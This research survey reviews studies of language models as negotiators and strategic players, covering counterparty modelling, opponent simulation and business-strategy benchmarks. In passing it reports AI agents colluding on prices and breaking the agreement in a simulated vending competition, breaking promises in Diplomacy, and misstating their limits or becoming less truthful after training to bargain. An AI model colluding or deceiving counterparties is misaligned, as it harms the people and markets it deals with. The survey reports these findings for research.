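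Data on human choices can considerably improve predictions, even in new games. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) wrote instructions for GPT-4o that described different depths of strategic reasoning, then found the mixture that best reproduced fewer than 200 human choices in the money request game. To test this mixture, they had 4,500 people play 1,500 games drawn at random from a set of 883,320 new ones.

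In the average game, the simulated players gave 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices as GPT-4o did without the instructions. They gave 1.38 times as much as the Nash equilibrium did, and 1.48 times as much as a standard model of limited reasoning. These figures suggest that GPT-4o without the instructions predicted people's choices slightly worse than the equilibrium did.

The content of the instructions mattered. When told to act like historical figures or Myers-Briggs personality types, GPT-4o sometimes matched people's choices in one version of the money request game, but failed to match them in others. The test covered only people's first attempt at each game, so it doesn't show how well the method would predict a rival who has been competing with the user for years.

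*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to studying how people change their minds. It turns criminal trials at London's Old Bailey into a game in which a prosecutor reveals evidence over three rounds and a model, playing the court, decides whether to convict. Without special instructions, the larger models came fairly close to following Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, although the order of the evidence also affected them.

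Real people often give evidence too much or too little weight. One of the equations that the researchers put into the prompts, Grether's model, allows for this:

odds of guilt after the evidence = (odds before)<sup>*α*</sup> × (strength of the evidence)<sup>*β*</sup>

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely that evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if he is innocent. When *α* and *β* are both 1, the equation is Bayes' rule. Suppose the chance of guilt starts at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, and the evidence is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty. Someone who follows Bayes' rule raises the chance of guilt to 57%, while someone with a *β* of 0.5, who underreacts to evidence, raises it to only 40%. If both convict whenever guilt is more likely than not, only the first person convicts.

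Large models could follow such equations from a prompt, but small ones could not do so reliably. Further training reduced three small models' errors in following the equations by an average of 26.5%. This figure does not measure how well the models predicted people.

The researchers estimated *α* and *β* from real verdicts in 446 court sessions covering 56,623 cases. Prompts that included these numbers matched the real verdicts roughly 4.7 to 9.1% better than prompts that only described a persona, at least for the stronger models. A persona can describe a stern judge, but it doesn't specify how much new evidence should change the judge's mind.

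Cheng and colleagues also trained small models to act as the prosecutor. Models trained against courts that updated their beliefs in various ways changed the court's beliefs by 2.5 to 12% more than models trained only against Bayesian courts. The courts in this test were other models, so the gain might not carry over to people.

The sessions averaged about 127 cases each, and few shop owners have records of that many decisions by a rival. Without such a record, an adviser can work out how the price cut would go against a rival that calculates carefully and against one that barely reacts to news, then check whether the recommendation is the same for both.

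## Do models use what they know about a counterparty?

Suppose a seller and a buyer have agreed on a price and are settling the other terms. Fast delivery is worth 6 to the buyer and costs the seller 2. Early payment is worth 5 to the seller and costs the buyer 1.

| Terms | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard delivery and payment | 0 | 0 |
| Fast delivery, with nothing in return | 6 | −2 |
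| Fast delivery in exchange for early payment | 6 − 1 = 5 | 5 − 2 = 3 |

If the seller learns that the buyer wants fast delivery, he can offer it as a favour and lose 2, or ask for early payment in return and gain 3. Learning what the buyer wants is counterparty modelling, and asking for something in return is strategic use. A seller who models the buyer but asks for nothing in return can end up worse off than one who knows nothing about the buyer and sticks to the standard terms.

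### A negotiation over a car

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, by Cosentino and three colleagues at the software company Salesforce, tested whether models make this mistake as players. Two copies of Qwen3-235B, a 2025 model, played the buyer and the seller of a car. They had to agree on ten terms: price, delivery time, down payment, trade-in value, model, colour, interior, warranty, servicing and accessories.

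Each side had random private weights for how much it cared about each term. The buyer always wanted a lower price and the seller a higher one, but their preferences on terms like the interior and the warranty were independent, which made trades like the one above possible. A score of 0 meant a side did no better than if it had walked away, and a score of 1 meant it got everything it wanted.

The researchers varied whether each side received a ranked list of the other's priorities, and ran 100 negotiations for each of the four combinations. The prompt also included instructions for using the list. Players were to give up something the other side valued only if they got something they wanted in return.

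| Who had the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Negotiations without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller knew the other side's priorities, the buyer's score rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. When the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, another 2025 model, the buyer's score rose by 0.070 and the seller's fell by 0.016. Chance is unlikely to explain the buyers' gains, but it could explain the sellers' losses. It is therefore safer to conclude that the sellers' knowledge helped the buyers and did not help the sellers.

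These averages appear to cover only completed deals. If a failed negotiation counts as 0 for both sides, the Qwen seller's average falls from 0.39 to 0.31 when it knows the buyer's priorities, while the buyer's barely changes (0.57 to 0.56). But Qwen's extra failures with the list of priorities may be due to chance, and DeepSeek-R1 failed about equally often with and without it.

### Where the bargaining went wrong

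The sellers may have overlooked or misunderstood the list. To check, Cosentino and colleagues had another model extract each player's beliefs about the other side from its written reasoning. One such belief was "the buyer wants a lower price". A belief counted as correct if it concerned one of the other side's five most important terms and was right about the direction that side preferred.

Informed buyers passed 70% accuracy by the middle of the negotiation, while informed sellers improved more slowly. Even players without a list did better than chance, so they had inferred some of their counterparty's preferences from the conversation. The informed players' high accuracy shows little more than that they had read the list, but it rules out failure to read it as the explanation for their poor results.

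The researchers then measured what players did with these beliefs. They compared each offer with the player's previous one and calculated how far it had moved towards what the player thought the other side wanted:

concession = sum of max(0, *d* × Δ) over the terms mentioned in the player's reasoning

Here *d* is +1 if the player thinks the other side wants more of something and −1 if it thinks the other side wants less. Δ is the change in the offer on a scale from 0 to 1. If a seller thinks the buyer wants a shorter delivery time (*d* = −1) and shortens it by half the scale (Δ = −0.5), the concession is 0.5.

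A player's own gain is how far the terms it cares about most move in its preferred direction, on average. Suppose the seller cares most about the price and the down payment. If an offer raises the down payment by 0.4 and leaves the price unchanged, the seller's own gain is 0.2. If the seller only speeds up delivery, its own gain is 0.

When a side offered a concession, its own gain was typically near zero or negative. The gain was lowest for the side with more information, whether buyer or seller.

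A negotiator can bargain well and still have a low own gain. Most negotiators open by asking for more than they expect to get, and each time they lower their price, it counts as both a concession and a loss on one of their own priorities. The measure also covers only one offer at a time, so it misses a favour that the other side returns in its next message. But these problems affect informed and uninformed players alike, so they don't easily explain why informed players did worse.

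Qwen sellers tended to offer what they thought the buyer wanted, while Qwen buyers tended to hold back what they thought the seller wanted. A seller with a list of the buyer's priorities therefore knew more precisely what to give away. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior got almost the same price as those who did not, with an average difference of less than $1,000.

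DeepSeek-R1 accommodated the other side in both roles, so the buyers' toughness may be particular to Qwen. The sellers' softness appeared in both models.

The instructions may have contributed to it. The researchers told players that making a deal was important and that any deal above their walk-away value was better than none. They set this value at the worst contract in the player's permitted range, so a player could hardly do worse by agreeing than by walking away. A real seller with other customers waiting would have more reason to hold out.

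In 123 negotiations over sedans, the final price was also closely related to the first price either side named, and only weakly related to how much either side cared about price. People also show this tendency, which psychologists call anchoring. Setting the opening price at random would show more clearly whether it affects the final price. If it does, a user might benefit more from advice on what price to name first than from a list of the other side's priorities.

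### Requiring a trade before each offer

If the sellers merely forgot to ask for anything in return, a reminder should help. In another experiment, Cosentino and colleagues had players complete a short plan before each offer. Players named something to concede and something to demand, then combined them in the form "I'll give them this if they give me that".

When both sides knew each other's priorities, requiring the plan raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20%. The seller's score rose from 0.440 to 0.463, the buyer's fell from 0.725 to 0.696, and the completed deals were no more efficient.

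In one exchange, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller then offered to include accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each proposal was a sensible trade by itself, but the seller's denied the buyer the higher allowance. The plan required players to state a trade but not to predict the other side's response.

However, both sides had to use the plan, so the experiment can't show whether it would help one side against an opponent without it. If both sides become tougher, their gains may cancel out and more negotiations may fail.

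### Trying out offers on a simulated opponent

A negotiator who knows what the other side wants still has to predict which offers it will accept. Suppose the seller in the delivery example considers three offers and estimates the buyer's chance of accepting each. If the buyer refuses, the standard terms apply and the seller gains nothing.

| Seller's offer | Gain if accepted | Chance of acceptance | Expected gain |
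|---|---|---|---|
| Fast delivery, with nothing in return | −2 | 100% | −2 |
| Fast delivery for early payment | 3 | 90% | 2.7 |
| Fast delivery for early payment and 3 more on the price | 6 | 40% | 2.4 |

The most demanding offer would still leave the buyer 2 better off, but the buyer may refuse it because it seems unfair or because they hope for a better one. The seller should make this offer only if the chance of acceptance is above 45%.

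Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, had models make this kind of comparison while they negotiated as players. The method is based on fictitious play, an old idea from game theory in which a player forms a conjecture from the opponent's past moves and then chooses a best response to it. Before each move, the system does the following:

1. It reviews its earlier negotiations with the same opponent.
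2. It thinks of several different strategies, normally five, and writes an offer and a message for each.
3. A separate copy of the model, or a related model, reads the record and imitates the opponent.
4. For each possible offer, the system plays out the rest of the negotiation against this imitation and records the result.
5. It sends the offer that led to the best simulated result.

After the negotiation ends, the system adds it to the record, which should make the next imitation more accurate. Liu and colleagues found that the simulations got better at identifying the best offer as the record grew. They also proved that the most a player can lose by relying on a flawed imitation grows in proportion to the errors in predicting the opponent's moves.

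The researchers tested the method in two games. In the first, a seller with a cost of 43 and a buyer with a budget of 63 bargained over a price. In the second, each player had plenty of the resource that the other player valued more. The table shows the gains in the price game over the same model answering normally. The differences between methods are more informative than the size of the gains.

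| Model | Role | One long answer that imagines every outcome | Five offers, rated by a model | Five offers, each tried on a simulated opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Buyer | 0.0 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Seller | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3 | Buyer | 2.6 | 4.1 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3 | Seller | 11.1 | 18.1 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | Buyer | 0.3 | −1.8 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3.3 | Seller | 5.3 | 10.6 | 14.7 |

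Simulation had the highest average every time, though often by less than the margin of error. For Qwen sellers, almost all of the improvement came from writing five offers and picking the best, but for Qwen buyers, simulation more than doubled the gain.

Asking a model to imagine all the outcomes in one answer worked less well, and in the resource game it sometimes produced worse results than letting the model answer normally. Ordinary users could try this version most easily, by asking a chatbot to think through how the other side would respond to several offers.

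Simulating four possible offers used about 6 to 13 times as many tokens as a normal answer, depending on the model, and simulating ten used about 13 to 29 times as many. Gemini 2.5 Flash got nearly all of the benefit with four offers (a gain of 12.1, compared with 12.7 for ten), but Llama's gain rose from 8.8 with four to 14.6 with ten. The system can run the simulations in parallel, so the user's waiting time need not grow as much as the number of tokens.

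These results don't establish that simulation would have helped the car sellers, because Liu and colleagues used simpler games in which the same two players met repeatedly. The improvement persisted when the researchers changed the opponent's limit before every negotiation, so it didn't come only from remembering that limit. But a user buying a house usually has no record of earlier negotiations with the seller.

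The method also has the imitation assume the best outcome for the player whenever the opponent's response is uncertain. This encourages ambitious offers, which is useful if the player can learn from a refusal before the next negotiation. But an employee asking for a raise may have only one chance, so a realistic estimate would be more useful.

### Do newer models still have this problem?

None of the studies of newer models repeats the car negotiation, but several test whether knowing about the other side helps. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), five models bargained over the price of everyday goods such as rice and soap. In each round, the buyer and seller named prices at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint.

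Each side had a limit beyond which it would lose money. In some negotiations, one side knew both limits and the other knew only its own and a range containing its opponent's. Standard bargaining theory predicts that the better-informed side will take most of the gain, but with all five models that side got the smaller share.

| Model | Seller's share when only the seller knew both limits | Buyer's share when only the buyer knew both limits |
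|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 35% |

In about two thirds of negotiations, the uninformed players' first offer was beyond the other side's true limit, so accepting it would have meant a loss. They later conceded more than they did when both sides knew everything, but still came out ahead. The informed players opened less aggressively and conceded more, even though they often made misleading statements about their own limits.

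Some of this may have been sensible. If an opponent seems unwilling to move, accepting a small gain is better than losing the deal, and an opponent who doesn't know your limit may not realise that its demands are extreme. But neither point explains why the informed players also made softer opening offers, before they had seen the other side's price.

Faster concessions can reduce a model's gains in other settings too. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded the most as a buyer and got 24% of the available gain. Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded little as a seller and got 73%, but it completed the smallest share of deals of any seller, 92%.

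*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that some models can use what they know. The researchers had 13 models bargain with a computer program that had a hidden price limit, a level of urgency and an attitude ranging from conciliatory to aggressive. Because they had written the program's rules, they could calculate a near-optimal way of bargaining with it and measure how far short of it each model fell.

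They then helped the models in two stages. First, they gave them the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to each possible combination of hidden traits. This closed only 1% of the gap for Claude Opus 4.7. Then they revealed the program's actual traits, which closed the rest. Opus did slightly better than the calculated strategy, which was possible because that strategy was an approximation. For the much older GPT-4o-mini, 98% of the gap remained even after they told it the traits.

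GPT-4o-mini therefore had the same weakness as the car sellers, while Opus 4.7 could use complete information very well. Yet in the experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, Opus 4.7 got a worse price when it had more information. The difference may be due to the opponent, which was a copy of Opus in one study and a program in the other. It may also be due to reasoning. Zhang and colleagues used the highest available reasoning setting, while Miceli-Barone and colleagues left Claude's extended thinking off to save money.

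Some versions of the program sent messages that hinted at its attitude, and all 13 models captured a smaller share of the available gain from these versions than from similar ones without the hints. Users usually have this kind of partial information, such as a remark suggesting that the other side is in a hurry. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs about the program but only average results.

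The newest models sometimes use exact information about a counterparty quite aggressively. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Pairs of models traded two resources, and both models were told either which resource the other valued more or exactly how much the other valued each one.

When GPT-6 Sol had exact values, it made more counteroffers that increased its own gain while reducing the total. In games that gave the second player more room to do this, these counteroffers rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. The second player's gain rose by 11 percentage points of the maximum total, while the first player's fell by 22.5 points. Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 showed the same pattern, unlike the car sellers, who were generous. Claude Sonnet 5 used the exact values to find better trades, and both of its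 players gained.

Both sides had the same information, so these results don't show that a player benefits from knowing more than its opponent. In a separate price negotiation, Erdogan and colleagues found that a player who had exact information but moved second could get less than an uninformed opponent who moved first. This may be due more to the rules than to the models, since in the shortest games the second player could only accept or refuse.

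Exact information led to a different mistake in an auction where three buyers and three sellers each named one price at the same time. When players knew one another's exact values and costs, sellers asked for more and most buyers offered less, so many profitable trades didn't happen. Opus 5.5 achieved 95% of the possible gains when players knew only how the others ranked, and 64% when they knew the exact figures. Players apparently didn't allow for the others also using this information to seek better prices.

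### Finding trades that help both sides

Some models are good at finding trades that don't require one side to outwit the other, such as fast delivery for early payment. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used negotiation exercises adapted from MBA courses. In an exercise about a job offer, 23 pairs of business students achieved 87% of the maximum joint gain on average. GPT-5 pairs achieved 96%, and Claude Opus 4.5 pairs 80%.

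The researchers also gave models a tool that tracked the other side's likely preferences and planned the next round. The tool raised Opus 4.5's result to 90% but made no detectable difference to GPT-5's. It worked better than the trade plan in the car experiment, perhaps because it carried information from one round to the next. The models and exercises also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

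A high joint gain doesn't show that a player can use its knowledge for its own benefit, so results against people are also relevant. GPT-5 took 60% of the gain when it negotiated the price of a property with students. In a hiring exercise, it took 46%, which is not significantly different from half. The students had just received training for that kind of exercise.

More capable models also did better in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which simulated supply-chain bargaining. They achieved more of the available gains and were less likely to accept contracts that left them worse off than no deal. Across these studies, models' failure to use what they know looks less like a fixed property than it did in the car experiment. The failure is still clearest when a model has more information than its opponent, or only partial information.

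### From negotiator to adviser

A model that gives away fast delivery when it plays the seller might still tell a human seller to ask for early payment. In the car experiment, the model playing the seller was talking to the buyer, so a habit of being agreeable would have led it to offer what the buyer wanted. An adviser talks to the seller, so the same habit might lead it to support the seller's plan, even if it demands too much.

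Models seem to use information differently when they aren't bargaining for one side. Erdogan and colleagues gave exact values to a mediator, which proposed trades that would maximise the total gain. Both players could refuse these trades. The results were nearly optimal, although direct negotiation in the same markets worked better with less information. Yang and Nyarko similarly found that most human pairs accepted the additions a model proposed after hearing from both sides. An adviser to one side has a harder task than a mediator, because it must also decide how much of the gain to ask for. But these results suggest that some of the car players' difficulty came from having to bargain turn by turn rather than from failing to identify a good trade.

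A model that gives advice only once, before a negotiation, avoids some of that difficulty and leaves the rest to the user. It can suggest asking for early payment, but the user has to respond if the buyer refuses or asks for a discount. Good advice would therefore include what to do after the most likely replies. When a user returns to the model after every message, the situation is closer to the one in the experiments, except that the user can still ignore or change the advice, as many people did in the three-way trading game.

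Training a model to bargain better can also make it less honest. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B to earn as much as possible. Training it as a buyer lowered prices by 45% of the available gain, but also made its statements less truthful. One training method made the seller so effective that the average price was above the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money. An adviser trained this way might recommend false claims that the user would then have to defend.

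Researchers could test advice directly with the delivery example. They would give a model the values of both terms, have it advise the seller, and check whether it recommended asking for early payment in return for fast delivery. They would then swap the buyer's priorities, so that early payment cost the buyer 6 and fast delivery was worth only 1 to the buyer. Each term would now cost the side granting it more than it was worth to the other side, so the right advice would be to keep the standard terms. A model that still recommended the trade would be following a general rule about asking for something in return, without using what it knew about this buyer.

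## Do strategy benchmarks include rivals who respond?

Unlike a negotiator, who hears back after every offer, a company may have to commit to a strategy for years while several competitors respond to it. Benchmarks of business strategy could test whether models foresee these responses, but one of the most detailed has no competitors who react to the player's moves. In that benchmark, from *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026), 34 models ran a simulated battery company.

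### Running a battery company

Business schools use the simulation, called Back Bay Battery, to teach managers when to invest in a new technology. The player runs the company for eight years. At first, an established type of battery brings in about 80% of revenue, and a new technology, the supercapacitor, brings in the rest. Each year, the player forecasts sales, sets prices and divides a small research budget between the two. The player is fired if sales are 50% below forecast in any year or if the company loses money three years in a row.

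Around the fourth year, foreign competition pushes down prices for the established battery. Supercapacitors sell poorly until several years of research take them past a technical threshold. Their sales can then grow very quickly. The best results usually come from protecting the battery business while investing early and modestly in supercapacitors.

Allen and McDonald renamed the company and its products in Back Bay Battery so that models could not recall the solution. When they asked six models how to win Back Bay Battery under its original name, four gave detailed descriptions that matched the published teaching materials. None could give useful advice about the renamed version.

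The researchers tested 21 proprietary and 13 open models, and compared them with the first attempts of 249 MBA students. The comparison with students is rough, because they played unsupervised and had been studying how new technologies disrupt established companies. The main score is the average of three results, each on a scale from 0 for the worst run to 1 for the best:

- total profit over the eight years
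- total revenue, leaving out supercapacitor sales in the final year
- supercapacitor revenue in the final year

Scores rose from GPT-3.5 to the models of early 2025, then fell. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and all four beat the average student. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, all from the second half of 2025, did worse than both the earlier models and the average student. Open models generally scored lower than proprietary ones.

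### Did the newer models get worse?

Allen and McDonald attribute much of the fall to the newer models' preference for the existing business. These models earned high profits but spent little on supercapacitors, so they ended with little revenue from that product. GPT-5, for example, stopped the research because it would take a long time and didn't suit current demand. The researchers suspect that training models to excel at coding and science has made them worse at handling uncertainty, but they did not test this.

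Profit also makes up only a third of the score. The other two thirds come from revenue measures that tended to rise and fall together across the models' runs (a correlation of 0.76). Yet the prompt didn't tell the models whether to pursue profit, revenue or growth, so maximising profit was reasonable.

Suppose one model scores 0.9 for profit, 0.3 for revenue and 0.2 for supercapacitors, while another scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. With equal weights, the second wins, 0.57 to 0.47. If profit counts for half and the other two results for a quarter each, they tie at 0.575. With any more weight on profit, the first model wins. Allen and McDonald warn that the combined score is sensitive to the weights and advise readers to look at the three results separately.

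Different weights would not fully solve the problem, because some of the newer models also lost the job early. In a version of the simulation without firing, GPT-5.2 came first and o3-mini dropped noticeably. o3-mini had done well largely because its cautious prices kept it in the job, and less because it invested in the new technology. Most of the other newer models still combined high profits with low supercapacitor revenue.

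Unclear instructions don't fully explain this pattern either. When the researchers told the models to maximise supercapacitor revenue while keeping the existing business profitable, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only slightly. o3-mini spent too much on the new technology and lost the job sooner. The newer models therefore do seem to have neglected supercapacitors, but whether this made them worse strategists overall depends on how much a company values growth over profit.

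### Competition without competitors

The score doesn't measure how well a model anticipates rivals, whatever weights it uses. Allen and McDonald note that the simulation represents competition through news and falling prices and is "not truly a multi-agent game". Foreign price pressure arrives around the fourth year whatever the player does, though the player can soften it. A model could ignore how competitors might respond to its own moves, such as by matching a price cut, and still get an excellent score.

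The simulation tests planning under uncertainty, which a good adviser also needs. But the rise in scores before early 2025 and the fall afterward are not evidence that models got better or worse at anticipating rivals' responses. Allen and McDonald ask for future benchmarks in which models compete with each other or with people.

### Markets where rivals respond

In *CEO Arena* (2026), eight companies, each run by a model, compete in one market for 500 simulated days. The models decide on prices, purchasing, marketing, research and service. To measure a model's effect, the researchers run the market twice, once with the model in charge of a company and once with a standard strategy in its place. The other companies keep the same managers and can adapt in both runs.

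In the price-cut example, the standard strategy might be to keep the price at $10, so that each shop earns $400 a month. If a model takes over one shop and cuts the price to $9, and the rival matches it, both shops earn $70 less. If the rival doesn't match it, the model's shop earns $50 more and the rival earns $160 less. The result therefore includes the effect of the rival's response, and the method also shows how much everyone else loses because of the model's strategy.

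Most of the models in *CEO Arena* had negative average returns, and some strategies that helped one company hurt the market as a whole. Records of the runs suggest that companies took customers from each other and that rivals set their own prices and spending in response. But returns alone can't show whether a company that lost money had failed to foresee a price war.

A model's results also depend on which competitors it faces. In *ERPBench* (2026), companies make decisions over six rounds of 30 simulated days, and one company's price or stock policy changes demand for all the others. The benchmark therefore varies the set of competitors instead of ranking models in a single market.

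*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) simulates two firms that decide how much to produce and invest, with the price depending on their total output. A model playing against a program that always chose the Nash equilibrium tried various strategies and gradually settled near the equilibrium over 100 periods. Prices also ended up near the equilibrium when the program chose its best response to the model. But when two models played each other, prices rose above that level and stayed there. The first result shows that a model can learn from repeated feedback. Advising a shop owner is harder because the owner can't try out 100 strategies before choosing one, so the model has to predict rivals' replies in advance.

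Vending-Bench, from the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, has versions with and without competitors. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-business version, in which a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year and deals with difficult suppliers, late deliveries and refund requests. The model's score is the money it has at the end. A later version called Arena adds competing models, as co-founder Lukas Petersson described in a talk published by AI Engineer (2026).

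*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines on a simulated busy San Francisco street. The models could email each other under pseudonyms, and they began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

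Breaking such an agreement is most profitable while the others keep to it. GPT-5.6 Sol may have expected them to respond slowly, or may not have considered their response at all. Asking each model to predict its competitors' prices before setting its own would help distinguish these explanations.

### Alliances and broken promises

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven powers fight over Europe before the First World War. Players negotiate and then submit their orders at the same time, so they must guess which promises the others will keep. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) had each model play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. The score rewards surviving, holding territory and winning early. Larger models generally did better, and o3 and Kimi-K2 did best.

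Predicting which promises will be kept matters in this game because models break many of them. Duffy and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify promises and check whether the next orders kept them. Of the four models they examined, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the smallest share of its promises (35% on average) and Kimi-K2 the largest (51%). All four broke promises of support or joint attack much more often than promises to stay neutral, so a player who treated all promises as equally reliable would make avoidable mistakes.

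But a model can score much higher in the game without predicting its opponents' moves any better. When the researchers rewrote the prompt to urge constant attack, Devstral-Small won nine out of ten games as France instead of three. The new prompt made it less passive but gave it no new information about what its opponents would do.

Some failures also have little to do with strategy. The game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid, and if a model couldn't correct an order, the software substituted one that kept the unit in place. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that similar substitute moves had distorted their own game tests.

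Some evidence suggests that models adapted to their opponents. Kimi-K2 wrote aggressive messages to weak opponents and more restrained ones to strong opponents. Duffy and colleagues suggest that it was considering the other players' abilities, but it may just have been reacting to a worse position on the board. The models also rated each other on a scale from enemy to ally after every negotiation. Comparing these ratings with who attacked next would show how well each model had predicted the others.

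### Testing advice by carrying it out

*CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) scores predictions and tests advice in Freeciv, an open-source game in which civilisations expand, trade, form alliances and fight. The game's built-in AI controls the civilisations, and the researchers can see everything hidden from the models, including how aggressive each civilisation is.

In one task, models read reports from the game and ranked the civilisations on traits such as aggression and interest in trade. Guessing would put half of the pairs in the right order. In the main setting, GPT-5.6 Sol was the most accurate, at 56%. Even a statistical method with much more detailed records got only 59%, so the civilisations' behaviour gave little evidence of their traits.

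In another task, the researchers changed one thing in a saved game, such as a civilisation's gold or its aggression, and ran the game both with and without the change. Models had to predict the difference. Claude Opus 5 predicted the direction correctly 65% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The score for predicting the size is

1 − (total error in the predicted effects) / (total size of the real effects).

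Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting no effect scores 0. If a change lowers a civilisation's score by 10 points and a model predicts a fall of 25, the error is 15 and the model scores −0.5. All eleven models scored below 0 in the main setting. They often overreacted, and they shifted their forecasts about as much for trivial changes as for important ones.

To test advice, Li and colleagues had Qwen3.8-Flash-Next control one civilisation and write a plan. Four models, including another copy of Qwen, then forecast how the plan would turn out and suggested changes. After receiving each adviser's response, the first Qwen could revise its plan or keep the original. It also reviewed the plan once without an adviser, because a second look might improve the plan even if the advice was useless.

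The researchers then carried out every version of the plan four times from the same saved game, for 20 turns each time, and compared the civilisation's final scores. They did this in 36 games.

| Adviser | Average gain over the player's own review | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.40 | −0.26 to 3.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.28 | −0.47 to 3.11 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 0.19 | −1.38 to 1.69 |
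| Kimi K3 | −0.66 | −2.70 to 1.33 |

All four intervals include zero, so the test does not establish that any of these advisers helped on average. The advisers did produce some good plans. The researchers used two trial runs to pick the best plan and scored it on the other two. Picking from all six plans scored 2.36 points higher than picking from only the original and the self-reviewed plan. Some of this gain may have come from having more plans, whoever suggested them, and a real user can't try out a strategy several times and then start over. When the researchers chose plans by the advisers' forecasts instead, they found no clear gain.

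### A rescue and a false alarm

The best example of useful advice comes from a game in which the player had nine cities, 83 gold and a hostile neighbour with ships and riflemen. Two cities had no defenders. The player's plan, which listed a 100% chance of losing them, was to give them up and buy nothing.

Claude Opus 5 pointed out that 100% was the chance of losing the cities if the neighbour attacked, not the chance that it would attack. It also noted that even one defender would force the enemy to fight for a city. An extra defender in a third city, Capuan, would reduce the chance of losing it in an attack from 81% to 3%. If an attack was 50% likely, for example, the overall risk would fall from about 40% to under 2%.

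The player bought the defender for 60 gold, moved another unit into one of the empty cities and started building defenders in the other. After 20 turns, its average score was 124.25, compared with 102.25 under the original plan. It kept an average of 3.75 cities instead of 1.75. The player's own review of the plan had raised the score to only 109.

Li and colleagues chose this case after the fact because the advice had worked, so it is an illustration, not a typical result. GPT-5.6 Sol's advice led to a slightly higher score in the same game. Opus also overestimated the original plan's final score, forecasting 132 to 174 when the actual scores were 83 to 111. Its advice was useful because it correctly identified which cities were worth defending.

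In another game, GPT-5.6 Sol estimated only a 7% chance of losing any city, but still recommended earlier tax rises and stronger defences. The player followed this advice and raised taxes even sooner than Sol had suggested. It lost no cities to attack under either plan, and the extra taxes slowed its research. Its final score was 8 points lower than under the original plan. An adviser can do harm by overreacting to a rival as well as by ignoring one.

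### Does any benchmark test the whole task?

A full test of strategic advice would have a model advise on a user's plan, let the rivals respond, and score how well the model predicted their responses. The table compares the main benchmarks on these points.

| Benchmark | Role tested | Do rivals respond? | Are predictions scored? | Is a user's plan involved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back Bay Battery | Player | No | No | No |
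| *CEO Arena* | Player | Yes | No | No |
| *ERPBench* | Player | Yes | No | No |
| *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* | Player | Yes, except the fixed program | No | No |
| Vending-Bench with competitors | Player | Yes | No | No |
| Diplomacy | Player | Yes | No | No |
| CivWorldBench | Observer and adviser | Yes | Yes, but not of rivals' replies to the plan | Yes, but the user is another model |

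None of these benchmarks meets every requirement of the full test. CivWorldBench comes closest, but its main prediction scores come from tasks separate from the advice. The forecasts that accompany the advice concern results such as the final score or the loss of a city, so a model could forecast the score correctly and still be wrong about what the neighbour would do. The rivals are also played by the game's built-in AI, which may be easier or harder to predict than people.

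Studies that aren't benchmarks leave different gaps. Hillenbrand and colleagues' pricing experiment had human users and rule-based rivals that responded, but it didn't score the chatbot's predictions. Romasanta and colleagues asked models for strategic advice, but no rival could respond to it. GENSTRAT tests models only as players.

### Putting a number on the quality of advice

A benchmark for strategic advice would also need a way to decide how serious a wrong prediction is. Handina, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners*, propose a measure for repeated games between two players. One player receives advice about the other's payoffs or behaviour, which may be wrong. The measure is the distance

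Γ = | *u*(*s*<sub>advice</sub>) − *u*(*s*<sub>true</sub>) |.

Here *s*<sub>advice</sub> is the plan that would be best if the advice were correct, and *s*<sub>true</sub> is the best plan against the real opponent. For either plan, *u* is what the player earns when the real opponent best-responds to it. A distance of 0 means that the player earns as much by following the advice as by playing the best plan.

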